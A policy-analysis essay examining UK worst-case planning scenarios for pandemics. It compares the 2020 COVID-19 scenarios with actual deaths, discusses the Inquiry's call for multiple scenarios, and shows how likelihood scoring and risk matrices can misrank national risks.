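The confusion also affected the probabilities. The chance of half a million deaths depended on whether the government would try to prevent them, so a one-in-five estimate for the worst case was partly a guess about what the ministers who were given that figure would decide. This dependence hardly mattered while SAGE believed that restrictions could not much reduce total infections, which may be why nobody drew attention to it, but it mattered a great deal after 16 March.

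### The worst case for the winter

By July 2020 the first wave had subsided, and officials needed figures for the winter. Several were in circulation. A report Vallance had commissioned gave a worst case of about 120,000 deaths, according to the BBC's *Coronavirus*. In mid-July SAGE asked its secretariat to check a worst-case death figure that officials might have been using for planning.

SAGE agreed an official reasonable worst-case scenario on 30 July 2020, which its modelling subgroup, SPI-M-O, set out in *Reasonable worst-case planning scenario* (2020). In this scenario, new infections double during August and double again in the first half of September. Government measures then hold them level until the end of October. Infections quadruple in November, after which new restrictions cut contacts outside the home to half their normal level until the end of March, with schools open throughout.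 This leads to 85,000 deaths from COVID-19 between July 2020 and March 2021, with a peak of 800 a day in late February.

Unlike the February scenario, this one included countermeasures, which makes it easier to compare with events. SPI-M-O's *Update on planning and reasonable worst-case scenarios* (2020) describes modelled cuts in contacts to 25%, 35% and 50% of normal, and the planning version used the weakest of these cuts. The modellers called it a scenario, not a prediction, and warned planners against relying on a single scenario. Journalists treated it as a prediction anyway, as in The Independent's *Second wave death toll set to surpass 85,000 forecast* (2020).

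Within ten weeks, The Independent reported, SAGE warned on 8 October that infections and hospital admissions in England were already above the worst-case planning levels. Deaths later exceeded the scenario too. The Week's *Britain's death toll could hit '85,000 in second Covid wave'* put the UK toll at about 45,000 in late October, and *Disease transmission and control modelling at the science–policy interface* put it at nearly 110,000 by 30 January 2021, a year after the first confirmed case. Roughly 60,000 to 65,000 people therefore died in three months, whereas SPI-M-O's weekly figures for the scenario add up to about 33,000 over the same period.

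The nine-month total ended much closer to the scenario. The government's count reached about 127,000 by the end of March 2021, which puts deaths since the previous July slightly above the scenario's 85,000. But the scenario has most of its deaths in February and March, and by then England was in a third national lockdown, schools were closed to most pupils, and vaccination was under way. The country reached the worst-case toll despite a much stronger response than SPI-M-O had assumed for those months.

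The autumn response, however, was weaker than in the worst-case scenario. SPI-M-O assumed that measures in mid-September would stop infections from growing for six weeks. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the government imposed weak restrictions and let the virus keep spreading rapidly, and that a short lockdown in late September or early October might have shortened or prevented the one that began on 5 November. A scenario that assumes ministers will act decisively at the right time is arguably not a worst case. SPI-M-O's listed assumptions also did not include any change in the virus. The Alpha variant, which spread more easily, drove up cases in late 2020, and Hallett, the Inquiry's chair, calls its arrival "entirely foreseeable".

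The winter worst case was too low for most of the period it covered, whereas the 2009 swine flu figures were too high. One breach does not prove that a worst case was badly chosen, but the evidence against this one is stronger than the total alone suggests, because actual figures exceeded it early, reached about twice its level at the height of winter, and did so partly for reasons that people could have anticipated.

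### Comparing the scenarios with the deaths

The UK's COVID-19 death toll is more than 230,000. The 2019 influenza scenario had 820,000 deaths, about three and a half times as many. The 2019 scenario for new diseases other than influenza had 200, less than a thousandth of the toll.

It is tempting to conclude that the influenza scenario was exaggerated, but the comparison does not support this. That scenario left out any response. The actual deaths occurred after lockdowns, changes in people's behaviour, better treatment and vaccines, and over more than three years, whereas SAGE expected its 520,000 within about three months. The sum that would have to be right is

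deaths if nobody had acted = deaths that occurred + deaths that the response prevented.

Nobody can observe how many people would have died without the response. If the response saved more people than it harmed, 230,000 is a minimum for the deaths the virus could have caused in the UK, and we can infer little from it about how much higher the true figure is.

Hallett concluded from modelling that England would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths by 1 July 2020 if the lockdown had started one week earlier. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reported this as a 48% reduction. If a seven-day delay can nearly double the number of deaths, then a death toll depends on the government's timing as much as on the danger of the disease.

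The assumptions inside a scenario are easier to check than its death toll. The 1% fatality rate held up fairly well. By July SPI-M-O was using an average of 0.8%, after correcting a small error and allowing for a drug that reduced deaths in hospital. But infections grew faster than assumed. In early March SAGE assumed that they doubled every four to six days, which would multiply them by 11 to 38 in three weeks. Officials knew of 19 cases on 28 February, but later modelling, which Birch cites, put total infections in England at 20,000 to 28,000 by 2 March and at 1.9 to 2.3 million by 23 March. That is growth of 68 to 115 times, or a doubling every three to three and a half days.

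Before 2020, officials misjudged the scale of what a coronavirus could do, and did so enormously in the entry for new diseases. In February and March 2020, they had roughly the right scale for an epidemic that nobody tried to stop, but they misjudged how likely it was and how soon it would arrive.

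## One scenario per risk, or several

In January 2021, as COVID-19 deaths were overtaking the winter worst case, the Cabinet Office's Civil Contingencies Secretariat commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to review how officials had produced the 2019 NSRA. Hallett describes this as the first external review of the assessment. The Academy submitted its review in September 2021 and advised officials to write several scenarios for each risk. In July 2026, the government was still deciding how far to follow that advice.

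### The engineers' review

The secretariat seems to have had doubts too. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published an extract of the review in which the secretariat's first questions to the Academy are what alternatives to the reasonable worst case exist, what they would add, and how to keep scenarios consistent.

The Academy's team interviewed people who manage risks in companies and public bodies, consulted experts, and wrote 17 case studies. Two of these describe organisations that plan with several scenarios. The oil company Shell tests its strategic decisions against sets of plausible but challenging scenarios, some reaching to 2100. The operator of Britain's electricity system published four scenarios for energy supply and demand up to 2050, which differ in how fast the country decarbonises and how much society changes. Planners could then look for investments they would be unlikely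 to regret whichever scenario came about.

These examples are only partly like a national emergency, because an energy planner chooses between investments over decades, while an emergency planner has to be ready next week. A case study can also show that an organisation uses a technique without showing that the technique left it better prepared. The Academy's best argument doesn't depend on the case studies. Its public account (Royal Academy of Engineering, 2023) advised officials to challenge the assumption that planning for the most serious version of a risk will cover the milder ones. Planning for a single worst case relies on that assumption.

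For serious risks, the Royal Academy of Engineering wanted officials to explain the worst case alongside several other plausible versions. It suggested a "playbook" that matches scenarios to the capabilities for dealing with them, which ministers could consult in the first uncertain days of an emergency. It accepted that this would take more resources. It also recommended clear criteria for choosing scenarios, with an emphasis on those that call for additional capability.

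The engineers also sketched a replacement for the whole method and tested it on flooding with staff from the environment department and the Environment Agency, among others. Officials would vary the place, depth and duration of a flood, and the failures it might cause, such as lost power or blocked roads. They would use that range to estimate each consequence, such as deaths or displaced people, and then judge how well prepared the country was, both for consequences that many emergencies share and for those specific to floods. They would plot the results on a matrix of impact against preparedness, because the Academy thought likelihood should count for less.

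The Academy made 13 recommendations and reported that the government had implemented many of them in the next edition of the NSRA. But three years after the review, Hallett found that the government had not clearly explained how it would implement the advice more fully.

### What the Inquiry recommended

Hallett's July 2024 report listed five major flaws in how the UK assessed risk. The first was relying too much on a single scenario. In her view, because influenza was the only pandemic-scale scenario, people throughout the system thought they did not need to prepare separately for another disease on that scale. In their evidence, Sir Patrick Vallance and his predecessor as chief scientific adviser, Sir Mark Walport, supported using a range of scenarios. So did Whitty and John Edmunds, who models infectious disease at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine.

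Her third recommendation asks the UK's four governments to move away from single reasonable worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range. Officials would consider how to prevent or reduce an emergency as well as how to deal with its consequences. They would also examine how risks combine, include long-term risks, estimate the effect on vulnerable people, and take account of what the country can do. Each nation's assessment would fit its own circumstances. In the Scottish assessment of 2018, officials replaced the UK's population figures with Scotland's but did not properly analyse what made Scotland different.

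Hallett wants scenarios "up to and beyond the reasonable worst case". The reasonable worst case excludes highly unlikely extremes by definition, so officials have deliberately set aside the scenarios beyond it. A government could not afford to stock up for all of them, but planners could still use them to find the point at which a plan breaks down, which they cannot learn from a scenario the plan was written to fit.

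Having several scenarios per risk also complicates the ranking, because each one has its own place on the matrix. In principle this is an improvement, since each scenario supplies another term of the expected-harm sum. But officials would have to define the probabilities with care. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that there is a 5% chance of a pandemic that kills at least 840,000 people and a 15% chance of one that kills at least 100,000. The 15% already includes the 5%, which leaves 10% for the milder kind, so a rough minimum for expected deaths is

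0.05 × 840,000 + 0.10 × 100,000 = 52,000.

Multiplying 100,000 by the full 15% would count the worst pandemics twice and bring the total to 57,000. Whether "the chance of the scenario" includes the chance of something worse rarely matters when each risk has one scenario, but it changes the total when a risk has several.

### Scenarios in which nobody acts

Hallett also criticised what officials assumed about the government's own response. Matt Hancock told her that officials had explicitly assumed large numbers of people would fall ill in a pandemic, and had not mentioned anything that might prevent it. He called this a failure of "doctrine", and Jeremy Hunt, his predecessor as Health Secretary, agreed. Whitty "half" agreed. He believed officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, but that it was also sensible to have a practical plan for when all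 else fails. Edmunds traced the problem to the influenza scenario, which assumed little mitigation.

In the 2014, 2016 and 2019 assessments, officials had explained that they left out countermeasures because the effect would depend on the virus and was therefore hard to predict. That is true. An unmitigated scenario also gives a good upper limit for hospital beds or mortuary space, which matter most when nothing else has worked. But it is useless for deciding how much testing, tracing and isolation a country needs, because their purpose is to reduce the number of people who fall ill. If officials had applied their own estimate of 100 contacts per case to the 32.8 million sick people in the 2019 influenza scenario, the result would have been 3.28 billion contacts, or fifty times the population, which is no use for planning a tracing service.

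The 2019 scenario for an emerging disease did imply a size for the service, about 200,000 contacts, but only because officials had assumed that tracing on that scale would stop the outbreak. Neither scenario resembled the situation in spring 2020, when the disease was too widespread for a small team of tracers but a much larger system might have slowed it. To decide how large to make that system, officials would have had to choose how many new cases a day it should handle. If there were 5,000 (an invented figure) and each had 100 contacts, tracers would have to reach 500,000 people a day. Ministers would then have had a specific proposal to consider, though they might well have refused to pay for it.

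People inside government had made the same criticism for years. In October 2013 Walport wrote to the Prime Minister, David Cameron, that officials used the risk assessment fairly effectively for handling emergencies and clearing up afterwards, but only "variably" for prevention and mitigation. He raised it with the Cabinet Office twice in 2014, and told the Inquiry that he was "beginning to sound like a broken record". In March 2017 the board that oversaw the 2019 assessment thought it admirable to support decisions about prevention, but did not want this to make the document less agile. Hallett calls that a missed opportunity.

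There is also a good argument for leaving countermeasures out of a scenario. Anyone who includes them has to guess how well they will work and whether ministers will use them in time, and the winter scenario of July 2020 went wrong partly because SPI-M-O's guesses were too hopeful. Officials also need an unmitigated scenario as a baseline for estimating what a countermeasure would achieve. This is a reason to write both kinds of scenario and label them clearly. Hallett found that officials had not always stated how much mitigation they were assuming.

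An unmitigated scenario is a poor basis for tracking progress, however, because its impact score cannot fall when the country prepares better. In its response to the Inquiry, the UK Government (2025) mentioned £460 million of new investment in pandemic preparedness and health protection. The pandemic's impact score will stay at 5 however well officials spend it, because the scenario leaves out what the money achieves. Even if the scenario included those gains, the open-ended top band would hide most of the improvement. The Academy wanted assessors to estimate the mitigated impact as well, so that it would visibly fall as plans improved. Hallett proposes that officials start from the risk to identify the capabilities the country needs, and then start from the capabilities it has to work out how large the risk is.

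### The case for one benchmark

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, gave Hallett two reasons for having so few scenarios. She said nobody could sensibly expect officials to foresee and prepare for every event. The system's approach was to use good risk assessment to identify the capabilities the country needed, then adapt them rapidly when events turned out differently. She was also concerned that multiple pandemic scenarios would take too many resources, and said the secretariat "did not realistically have the capacity" for them.

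In its fullest reply, in January 2025, the UK Government agreed that officials should not base risk assessment and planning "in isolation" on a single reasonable worst case. It said that Cabinet Office guidance already required departments to generate several scenarios when assessing the impact of a risk, and that the NSRA had separate entries where different versions of a risk might need significantly different planning or responses. It promised to make variations and additional scenarios more prominent, to consider testing them in national exercises, and to state the assumptions behind each assessment more explicitly.

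But the government kept the single worst case because it believes one "plausible yet challenging" scenario is the right benchmark for building generic capabilities. Departments then consider variations when they plan. In *UK Covid-19 Inquiry*, its response to the same report, the Scottish Government accepted Hallett's recommendation and credited the UK government with using multiple scenarios since 2022 where planning differs. Paul Taylor, a trustee of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the UK government's progress.

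The government's defence is sound for capabilities such as shelter or mortuary space, where preparing for the largest plausible demand also covers smaller ones. It fails where a milder event needs something different, such as contact tracing, or borrowing generators from neighbouring areas during a regional power cut. In a national power cut nobody has generators to spare, so a plan for one may contain no arrangements for lending them.

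The government's rule is nearly the same as the Academy's. The government writes a separate entry when a version of a risk needs different planning, and the Academy told officials to look for scenarios that need additional capability. They disagree mainly about how often the rule applies, and the government's record on pandemics suggests that it has applied the rule too rarely.

Hammond's point about capacity deserves more weight than Hallett gives it. Each scenario needs evidence, a likelihood score, impact scores on seven dimensions and expert review. Three scenarios for each of the 87 standalone risks would make 261, which is a lot of work for departments that also have to plan. But only six entries on the 2026 matrix have the top impact score. Two extra scenarios for each of those would add 12, fewer than the 21 UKHSA has already written on health alone.

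Writing extra scenarios may achieve little by itself, though. In the 2019 influenza entry, officials included alternatives with death tolls from 65,600 to 3.28 million, yet the country went on preparing for the main figure. So the promise to make variations "more prominent" is weak. A second scenario matters when somebody has to build and test something because of it, which takes far more work than adding a paragraph to a classified document.

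Hammond also said that officials should adapt general capabilities as events unfold, which works only if the country already has suitable capabilities. Hallett found that the UK lacked a system for testing, tracing and isolating people that it could scale up in a pandemic. She also found that the government virtually abandoned its influenza strategy as soon as it faced a real pandemic. The government adapted in 2020, but it had to build much of what it needed while the virus was spreading.

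### The pandemic scenario since 2022

The 2022 assessment was the first in which officials could apply these lessons. Its disease chapter, which the Inquiry later published in redacted form as the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Human, Animal and Plant Disease*, has a generic pandemic in place of influenza. Officials describe an unmitigated pandemic with "an unassumed transmission route", in which half the population falls ill, 4% of those people need hospital care and 2.5% of them die. With a population of 67 million, this gives

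people ill = 67 million × 0.5 = 33.5 million

people in hospital = 33.5 million × 0.04 = 1.34 million

deaths = 33.5 million × 0.025 = 837,500, or about 840,000.

These are the published figures, so the arithmetic is sound. But when officials took influenza out of the title, they kept the 50% and 2.5% that the Department of Health had used for influenza in 2014. The extra 20,000 deaths since 2019 come from a larger population.

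The Cabinet Office's *Pandemic*, a public online entry from before the 2026 edition, describes a "respiratory pandemic with an unassumed transmission route", which is a contradiction. It later says that the scenario is based on an influenza-like illness. Choosing a respiratory disease is defensible, because experts consider one the most likely cause of the next pandemic, given those since 1900. The scenario's death toll also covers SAGE's February 2020 worst case for COVID-19, which was about 520,000 deaths. The scenario would have worked as a benchmark for hospital beds in a coronavirus pandemic.

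The entry lists three variations: a coronavirus, an enterovirus (one of a family of viruses that are usually mild but can infect the nervous system) and a sexually transmitted infection. It gives no illness rate or death toll for any of them, so a planner couldn't use it to estimate how many clinics a sexually transmitted pandemic would require.

The list of what the country would need has improved much more. The 2019 list for influenza had no contact tracers. In 2022 officials included isolation of suspected cases and contact tracing that could expand with demand, and the online entry also has laboratory and rapid tests, protective equipment and border measures. None of these items has a quantity. Officials could not work out quantities from this scenario because they still assume that no intervention reduces transmission.

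The figures have hardly changed since. The UK Government still uses a 50% illness rate in its 2026 guide, but cautions that the true share could be higher or lower. In UKHSA's influenza scenario, adapted from the pandemic scenario in the 2025 register, 33.5 million people fall ill and 4% of them are hospitalised. A quarter of the hospital patients, or 335,000 people, need the highest level of critical care.

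Officials also revised the smaller scenario in 2022. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's copy of the entry, up to ten infected people arrive before border measures begin, 2,000 people catch the disease and 500 of them die, up from 200 deaths in the previous version. Staff trace up to 200,000 contacts, and the outbreak ends within two to six months. Officials assume that people show symptoms before or when they become infectious. That makes tracing much easier than it was with COVID-19, which people could pass on before they felt ill.

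Officials now state that if containment failed, the outbreak would become a large epidemic or a pandemic, which they cover in the other entry. They left that step out before 2020. But they still have no scenario between 500 and 840,000 deaths, such as an epidemic that a vigorous response partly controls.

The same entry also helps narrow down the government's unpublished rule for combining impact scores. The outbreak scored 5 for the economy and 5 for essential services but only 4 overall, so in 2022 officials did not just take the highest of the seven scores. A plain average would have been 3.1, which rounds to 3. Leaving out the environment, which scored 0, gives an average of 3.7, which rounds to 4. That rule also fits the pandemic, which scored 5 on every dimension except the environment and 5 overall. Two entries are too few to prove it, and officials may have changed the rule since.

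### A second assessment for health

In January 2025 the government said that UKHSA was adapting the NSRA's method for a separate document that would explore more health hazards, with several sets of planning assumptions and some mitigated scenarios. That document, the first Health Security Risk Assessment, came out on 11 June 2026. UKHSA counts 22 risks in it, made up of 21 scenarios and one variation in which Zika replaces dengue as the disease that a newly established mosquito brings.

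For each hazard, analysts identified the forces that would shape it over five years, such as health technology and people's behaviour, and judged how each would develop in a high-impact worst case. Readers can check these judgements as well as the death toll. The table compares four of the respiratory scenarios from the two assessments.

| Scenario | What the response achieves | People infected or ill | Deaths |
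|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, NSRA 2022 | Nothing | 33.5 million | about 840,000 |
| Coronavirus pandemic, UKHSA 2026 | Restrictions, testing and a vaccine bring cases down after six months | 10 million confirmed | 100,000 in the first year |
| Emerging disease, NSRA 2022 | Isolation and tracing stop the outbreak | 2,000 | 500 |
| Avian influenza, UKHSA 2026 | Health authorities bring the outbreak under control | 2,000 | 500 |

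The coronavirus scenario fills the gap that the NSRA left and, as the critics wanted, includes a response that works imperfectly and takes time. It is less convincing as the worst plausible case. UKHSA's analysts assume a virus about as severe and transmissible as the one that causes COVID-19, a population without immunity, and a vaccine that takes around three months to develop and begin to roll out. In 2020 the vaccine took until December. The UK recorded nearly 110,000 deaths in the year after its first confirmed case, so this worst case is slightly milder than something that has already happened. A vaccine might come faster next time because the agency can draw on partnerships from the last pandemic, but planners should not count on that until someone has done it.

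Mixing the two kinds of scenario also distorts the ranking. UKHSA names influenza and coronavirus pandemics as its two highest risks. In the influenza scenario, the virus spreads through the population before preventive measures can stop it, while in the coronavirus scenario a vaccine and restrictions hold the virus back. The matrix doesn't show how much of the difference between the scenarios comes from the virus and how much from the response, so readers can't use it to judge which virus is more dangerous.

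The agency also acknowledges that respiratory diseases may rank too high because it did not write a pandemic scenario for every route of transmission. It may add others in future editions. Emerging infections such as Ebola and Nipah have low impact scores partly because analysts assumed that health workers would detect them early and respond well. That assumption is realistic given the country's record with such diseases, but a cut in surveillance would make the scores wrong even if the diseases stayed the same.

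### The eight linked scenarios and the unfinished review

The UK Government describes the 2026 register as 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. Judging by the numbering on the matrix, the linked scenarios seem to be variants of the same risk rather than emergencies that set one another off. Five of the numbers are split into lettered entries, with two each for 25, 30 and 59, three for 53 and four for 58. That makes 13 entries for five risks, or eight extra, which matches the number of linked scenarios.

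The name is easily confused with "linked risks", a section of the classified assessment. The Scottish Government describes these as risks that cause another risk or make it more likely. Dan Jarvis, the Cabinet Office minister, told MPs in March 2026 that officials encourage policy makers to look for linked and compound risks at every update (Jarvis, 2026, *National Security*). The eight extra entries seem to have a different purpose. The three under number 53 are coastal, river and surface-water flooding. The four under number 58 are probably animal diseases, since the 2022 assessment had separate scenarios for foot and mouth disease, avian influenza, African swine fever and African horse sickness.

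All three flood scenarios are in the same box on the matrix, so separating them made no difference to the ranking. They presumably have separate entries because a storm surge, a swollen river and a cloudburst need different warnings and defences. The two electricity entries do differ in impact, with a national power failure scoring 5 and the other scoring 3, so a reader can compare a bad version with a less bad one.

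Pandemics have only one scenario, despite having one of the highest combinations of scores on the matrix. In 2022 officials split animal disease into four scenarios because different pathogens have different consequences and planning requirements. The same is true of human pandemics, yet a coronavirus pandemic is only a named variation without figures, while African horse sickness has its own scenario. The health department has been working on a response plan for respiratory disease, to be followed by plans for diseases that spread by other routes, such as food, sex or insect bites. Planners will therefore have only one scenario for estimating the scale of these different pandemics.

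The government used to produce a new edition of the assessment about every two years, but since the 2022 edition it has updated risks several times a year as evidence or circumstances change. The Academy had recommended something similar, with the timing to depend on how fast each risk changes. By the summer of 2025 officials also had five expert groups reviewing the updates and were setting up three more, according to the UK Government. More frequent updates should prevent a repeat of the SARS-based figures, which officials carried from one edition to the next, but they do not add scenarios, so a single benchmark can still be too narrow.

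A separate review of the NSRA's method is to consider whether to have more scenarios. In July 2025 the government said the review would begin late that year and examine how to refer to variations and additional scenarios more prominently. It had also begun work with the Academy on a pilot of the preparedness approach, which it had promised to carry out by 2026.

A year later, the UK Government (2026) said in its July progress report on resilience that officials were still reviewing the method, partly to "consider multiple risk-scenarios", and would implement the lessons from 2027. Any change will therefore reach departments more than five years after the engineers recommended it. The same report describes the NSRA and the register as having a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk, and officials had just assessed all 23 of the government's response capabilities against planning assumptions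 drawn from such scenarios.

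## How much likelihood should count in the ranking

If officials write several scenarios for each risk, they need a likelihood for each one. Yet many of the people who asked for more scenarios also thought that likelihood already counted for too much. Officials use likelihood to decide whether a scenario belongs in the assessment and, if it does, where to place it on the matrix. Critics have mostly attacked the second use, although the first can have a larger effect on what the country prepares for.

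### The exclusion threshold

In the 2014 and 2016 assessments, officials left out any hazard with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening at least once in five years. That is about 1 in 100,000 a year. For 2019, Hallett gives the threshold as 1 in 100,000 over one to two years. If that means one year, the annual threshold is about the same as before, and if it means two, it is about half as high.

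The 2019 method paper, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), uses both periods on the same page. Officials also made an error when converting the threshold to a percentage, writing 0.00001% instead of 0.001%. A department that relied on the percentage would have applied a threshold a hundred times too low.

The probability threshold applied only to accidents and natural hazards. For attacks, officials required credible intelligence that somebody had the intent and the capability, according to the 2016 method paper, also released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). In 2019 they added that the country had to be vulnerable to the attack. It is hard to say whether the test for attacks was stricter than the probability threshold.

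A fixed threshold also ignores how bad the scenario is. An event with a 1 in 500,000 chance each year of killing all 67 million people in the UK would have an expected harm of 134 deaths a year, but the rule would exclude it. An accident with a 1% chance over five years of killing 1,000 people would pass easily, with an expected harm of two deaths a year. When an event has never happened, nobody can tell a 1 in 500,000 chance from a 1 in 50,000 chance. That is the best defence of the threshold, but it is also a reason not to let such an estimate decide whether officials look at the scenario.

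The filter matters most when officials decide how much of a resource the country needs. The Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019) sets each planning assumption at the highest impact that any of the assessed risks would cause. For excess deaths, the highest is 820,000, from pandemic influenza, and the next highest is 3,000, from cold weather. Moving influenza to a lower likelihood band would not have changed the planning figure, but excluding it from the assessment would have cut the figure by more than 99%.

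The threshold did not keep a coronavirus pandemic out of the assessment. Jimmy Whitworth, an expert witness on infectious disease, told Hallett that one had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020. But likelihood may have helped keep it out in another way. Under the 2019 rules, officials could leave out a scenario if its impact was similar to that of a more likely risk. A coronavirus pandemic would have looked much like an influenza pandemic but, judging by the past century, less likely. It is unclear whether officials applied the rule to coronaviruses, but they assumed that influenza could represent every pandemic.

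### The likelihood score

In 2016, officials scored the likelihood of hazards as percentages and that of attacks on a separate scale of "plausibility". In 2019 they put both on a common scale, which allowed direct comparison for the first time. But the Cabinet Office admitted that its intelligence method tended to push malicious risks towards the likely end of the matrix. Officials also had less confidence in those scores than in scores for hazards with a long and reliable historical record.

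The Cabinet Office warned that some risks had moved on the matrix only because the method had changed. Its examples were storms, cold weather and snow, animal disease and pandemic influenza. A minister comparing the 2016 and 2019 matrices could have wrongly concluded that the risks themselves had changed.

Scoring one scenario on behalf of a group can also understate the chance that something in the group will happen. Officials chose foot and mouth disease to represent animal diseases because it would do the most damage, although African swine fever, avian influenza and bluetongue were all more likely. The Cabinet Office acknowledged that this could "mask cumulative risk". If five diseases each had an independent 10% chance of reaching the UK, the chance of at least one arriving would be 41%, but a matrix that included only one of them would show 10%.

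### The case for giving it less weight

The Royal Academy of Engineering argued that likelihood should not be the main basis for setting priorities, because officials cannot estimate it confidently for every kind of risk. It wanted decisions to depend on impact and on how well the country can prevent, reduce, respond to and recover from the harm. Hallett agreed, since governments should plan for unlikely events too. Sir Mark Walport and Sir Patrick Vallance, both former chief scientific advisers, told her it was a mistake to focus on likelihood. Vallance had already asked readers of the 2019 assessment, in a foreword he co-signed, to concentrate on the planning that follows from a risk rather than its place on the matrix.

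Oliver Letwin, a former minister for government policy, put the argument most plainly when he said that very unlikely events with huge impacts "will nevertheless have huge impacts" if they occur. A House of Lords committee had come to a similar view. Its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), argued that the government's assessment dealt poorly with unlikely but extremely damaging events and that the country needed more general resilience. In its reply, the UK Government welcomed the committee's recommendations and said it had considered them alongside the Academy's review. It also praised the assessment for using one consistent method for malicious and non-malicious risks. That consistency depends partly on the common likelihood scale.

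Letwin's point is a good reason not to rank risks by likelihood alone, but it does not show that likelihood should count for less than it does in expected harm, where a huge impact already makes up for a low probability. Suppose one event has a 0.1% chance of killing a million people and another has a 50% chance of killing 1,500. The expected tolls are 1,000 and 750, so the rarer event is the greater danger. The register would give both an impact score of 5 and rank the more likely event higher. Giving likelihood less weight would bring the two closer to a tie, but extending the impact scale would put them in the right order.

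The Academy's point about confidence is stronger, though it applies to impact as well. Before 2020, officials put the toll of a new coronavirus at 200 deaths, and the real toll was more than a thousand times higher. If uncertainty were enough reason to drop the likelihood score, the impact score would have to be dropped too.

Sedwill made the opposite complaint about 2020, that ministers had heard too much about the worst case and too little about the most likely one. The two complaints are compatible, because someone building a reserve years in advance should care about unlikely disasters, while a minister facing an outbreak needs to know what will probably happen.

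### Ranking without likelihood

If risks were ranked by impact alone, a risk's place would depend on how severe a scenario its author chose to write. In 2016, for example, the entry for emerging infectious diseases had the Black Death as its upper range. If only impact counted, the health department could have moved that risk to the top of the matrix by making the Black Death its main scenario, with no new evidence about any disease. Scoring likelihood as well discourages this.

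Scenarios that pass the plausibility threshold can still differ greatly in likelihood, so excluding implausible ones would not solve the problem. The threshold would include both a scenario with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 and one with a yearly chance of 3%. If each would kill 100,000 people, their expected harms are 1 death and 3,000 deaths a year, but a ranking based only on impact would treat the two scenarios as equal.

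Likelihood matters because preparation costs money. Hallett herself accepts that there are "proper limits to preparedness and resilience", and that a false alarm may cost more than the disease would have. She wants governments to avoid both complacency and overreaction. Without some estimate of probability, a government cannot tell whether it is being complacent or overreacting, because preparing for a catastrophe always looks cheap compared with the catastrophe itself.

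### How bands put risks in the wrong order

Keeping likelihood on the matrix does not guarantee a sensible ranking either. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox examined how well matrices reproduce a ranking by expected harm, which he took as correct. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of risks. It can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. When more severe risks tend to be less likely, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

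Cox's simplest example rates risks on frequency and severity, each on a scale from 0 to 1 that is divided into "low" and "high" at 0.5. A risk that is low on both gets a low rating, and a risk that is high on one gets a medium rating. The frequency and severity of each risk in the example add up to 0.75.

| Risk | Frequency | Severity | Rating | Frequency × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.40 | Low | 0.140 |
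| B | 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

B gets the higher rating, but A is more than twice as large. Among risks whose frequency and severity add up to 0.75, every risk rated medium is smaller than every risk rated low, so anyone who used the matrix to choose between one rated medium and one rated low would always choose wrongly.

National risks have some of this pattern, because a department that writes a worse scenario usually has to accept a lower likelihood. In the register's bands, an event with a 24% chance of killing 1,000 people scores 4 for impact and 4 for likelihood, and its expected toll is 240 deaths. An event with a 0.25% chance of killing 1,100 people scores 5 for impact and 2 for likelihood, and its expected toll is about 3. The Academy's advice to put impact first would rank the second event higher, although its expected toll is nearly ninety times smaller. If the second event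 killed 840,000 people instead, its expected toll would be 2,100 and putting impact first would be right. Its scores would still be 5 and 2, so the scores alone can't show which event should rank higher.

The current register has a tie at the top. The Business Continuity Institute's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) identifies a pandemic and the failure of water infrastructure as the two most severe risks, both potentially catastrophic and both with a high likelihood. The matrix doesn't help a reader decide which of them should get the next million pounds.

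Cox's criticism is of limited use to officials because his test requires probabilities and harms that are accurate enough to multiply. An official who had such numbers could rank risks by them and wouldn't need a matrix. For many attacks and new diseases the government lacks them, so it can't work out which pairs of risks the matrix has reversed. It can still treat the matrix as a rough sorting and look more closely at risks near a boundary. The Cabinet Office gave similar advice in 2019, when it wrote that a risk's position or colour should not dictate strategy on its own.

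### A 3% chance and 750,000 deaths

Likelihood and impact must also describe the same event, and this is easy to get wrong. When Matt Hancock became Health Secretary in July 2018, his briefing papers included a note from Clara Swinson, the health department's director general for global and public health. She told him that the chance of a pandemic in any year was 3%, "based on 3 pandemics in the 20th century", and that the reasonable worst case was 750,000 deaths. The natural way to combine these figures is to multiply them:

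0.03 × 750,000 = 22,500 deaths a year.

But 3% was the chance of an influenza pandemic of any severity, while 750,000 was the death toll of the worst plausible one. The 3% was based on three pandemics that were much less deadly, and Hallett gives approximate UK deaths for each.

| Pandemic | UK deaths |
|---|---|
| 1918–20 | 228,000 |
| 1957–59 | 5,000 |
| 1968–70 | 37,500 |
| Total | 270,500 |

The average is about 90,000 deaths per pandemic. Over a century with three pandemics, that comes to

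0.03 × 90,167 = 2,705 deaths a year,

which is about an eighth of 22,500.

The 8.3-fold gap is the product of two factors. The worst of the three pandemics killed about 2.5 times as many people as the average one, and the planning scenario had about 3.3 times as many deaths as the worst one. Population growth explains part of the second factor, since the UK had about two-thirds as many people in 1918 as it has now. Scaling all three tolls to the present population raises the yearly figure to roughly 4,000, still less than a fifth of 22,500.

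The historical death tolls are uncertain. Hallett attaches special caveats to those for 1957 and 1968, and her table also lists a 1977 influenza outbreak with about 6,000 deaths, which Swinson presumably did not count. These problems matter little because 1918 accounts for 84% of the total. If the 1957 toll were really five times as high, the yearly figure would rise only from 2,705 to 2,905. A more serious weakness is the small sample of three pandemics in a century, since one more like 1918 would nearly double the result.

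Swinson could have matched the probability to the death toll by telling Hancock either that there was a 3% chance of a pandemic, which would kill 90,000 people on average, or that there was a much smaller chance of one that would kill 750,000. A rough upper limit for that smaller chance can be worked out from the historical record. Even if pandemics that severe had caused all the pandemic deaths on record, they could have happened in at most about 0.4% of years, or 0.5% after allowing for population growth.

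The mistake exaggerated the danger of influenza, so it is unlikely to have made Hancock complacent. The figures appeared in a single paragraph for a new minister, and there is no sign that anyone multiplied them. But the same note called influenza the government's highest risk, and a minister who combined the two figures would have thought its lead over the other risks was several times larger than the record supports.

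### Whose likelihood the register scores

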